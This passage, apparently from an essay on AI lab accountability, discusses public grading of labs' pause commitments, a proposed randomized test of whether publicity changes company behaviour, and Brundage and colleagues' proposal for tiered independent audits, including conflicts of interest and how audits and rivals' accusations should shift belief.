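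The graders' finding that four labs had weakened or dropped their promises to pause is more informative than the average grades, because readers can compare the old and new texts. Public grading did not prevent these changes, though it may have slowed them by an unknown amount. Publicity may also discourage labs from making promises, since a lab that never promised to pause cannot be publicly criticised for breaking that promise. Graders can reduce this problem by marking labs that never made a promise lower than labs that made one and later weakened it.

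The institute could run a much better test of whether publicity changes what companies do, which further annual grades cannot show. It already gives each company recommendations, so it could publish a random half of them, send the rest privately, and count how many from each half the companies had adopted six months later. With nine companies and ten recommendations each, each half would contain 45. If companies adopted 50% of the public recommendations and 30% of the private ones, the 20-point difference would be about twice its standard error, which is just enough to take seriously. The institute would have to withhold some advice from the public for six months, and companies might treat private requests differently once they knew about the experiment.

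### Whether auditors would replace rivals

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to have access that rivals lack to a lab's internal records, staff and models. They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best outside assessments today. They recommend that the most advanced labs soon adopt the second. Auditors would then see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation, including AI systems it uses only internally. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

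Several of these authors have an interest in the proposal because they work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, which might get more work if audits became normal. Auditors would also have a conflict of interest if the labs paid them, because a harsh auditor might lose the next contract. Brundage and colleagues want to explore other ways of paying auditors, and standard terms that stop a company from shopping around for a lenient one. They also propose a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

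Good audits would make vague accusations from rivals much less important, but readers would still need to listen to rivals who bring evidence. In the earlier example, a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab skipped safety tests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that auditors catch 70% of labs that skipped them and wrongly fault 2% of those that did not. A clean audit should lower the reader's estimate to about 12%. An uncheckable accusation from a rival, at the rates in the earlier example, should then raise it only to 19%, while a checkable claim that the lab skipped the tests should raise it to 86%.

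Rivals could also check, and point out, whether a lab had excluded its most dangerous model from the audit or changed a model since it was audited. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A competitor who uses the product every day might notice such a change before the auditor returns. The competitor would know less about the lab's security and internal decisions, and the public might see only a summary of the auditor's findings on them. The lab could then answer criticism by saying it had passed its audit, which would be hard to challenge using only a short summary.

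An audit does not punish anyone by itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could demand audits from companies that sell to them, and that insurers could require the results before covering AI risks. Without such consequences, a lab could receive a bad report and change little, much as many chemical firms took part in Responsible Care but changed little. Regular audits would at least supply the measurements missing from the history of facial analysis. If auditors examined every lab in the same way each year, researchers could see whether a lab criticised by rivals fixed a fault sooner than other labs with the same fault.
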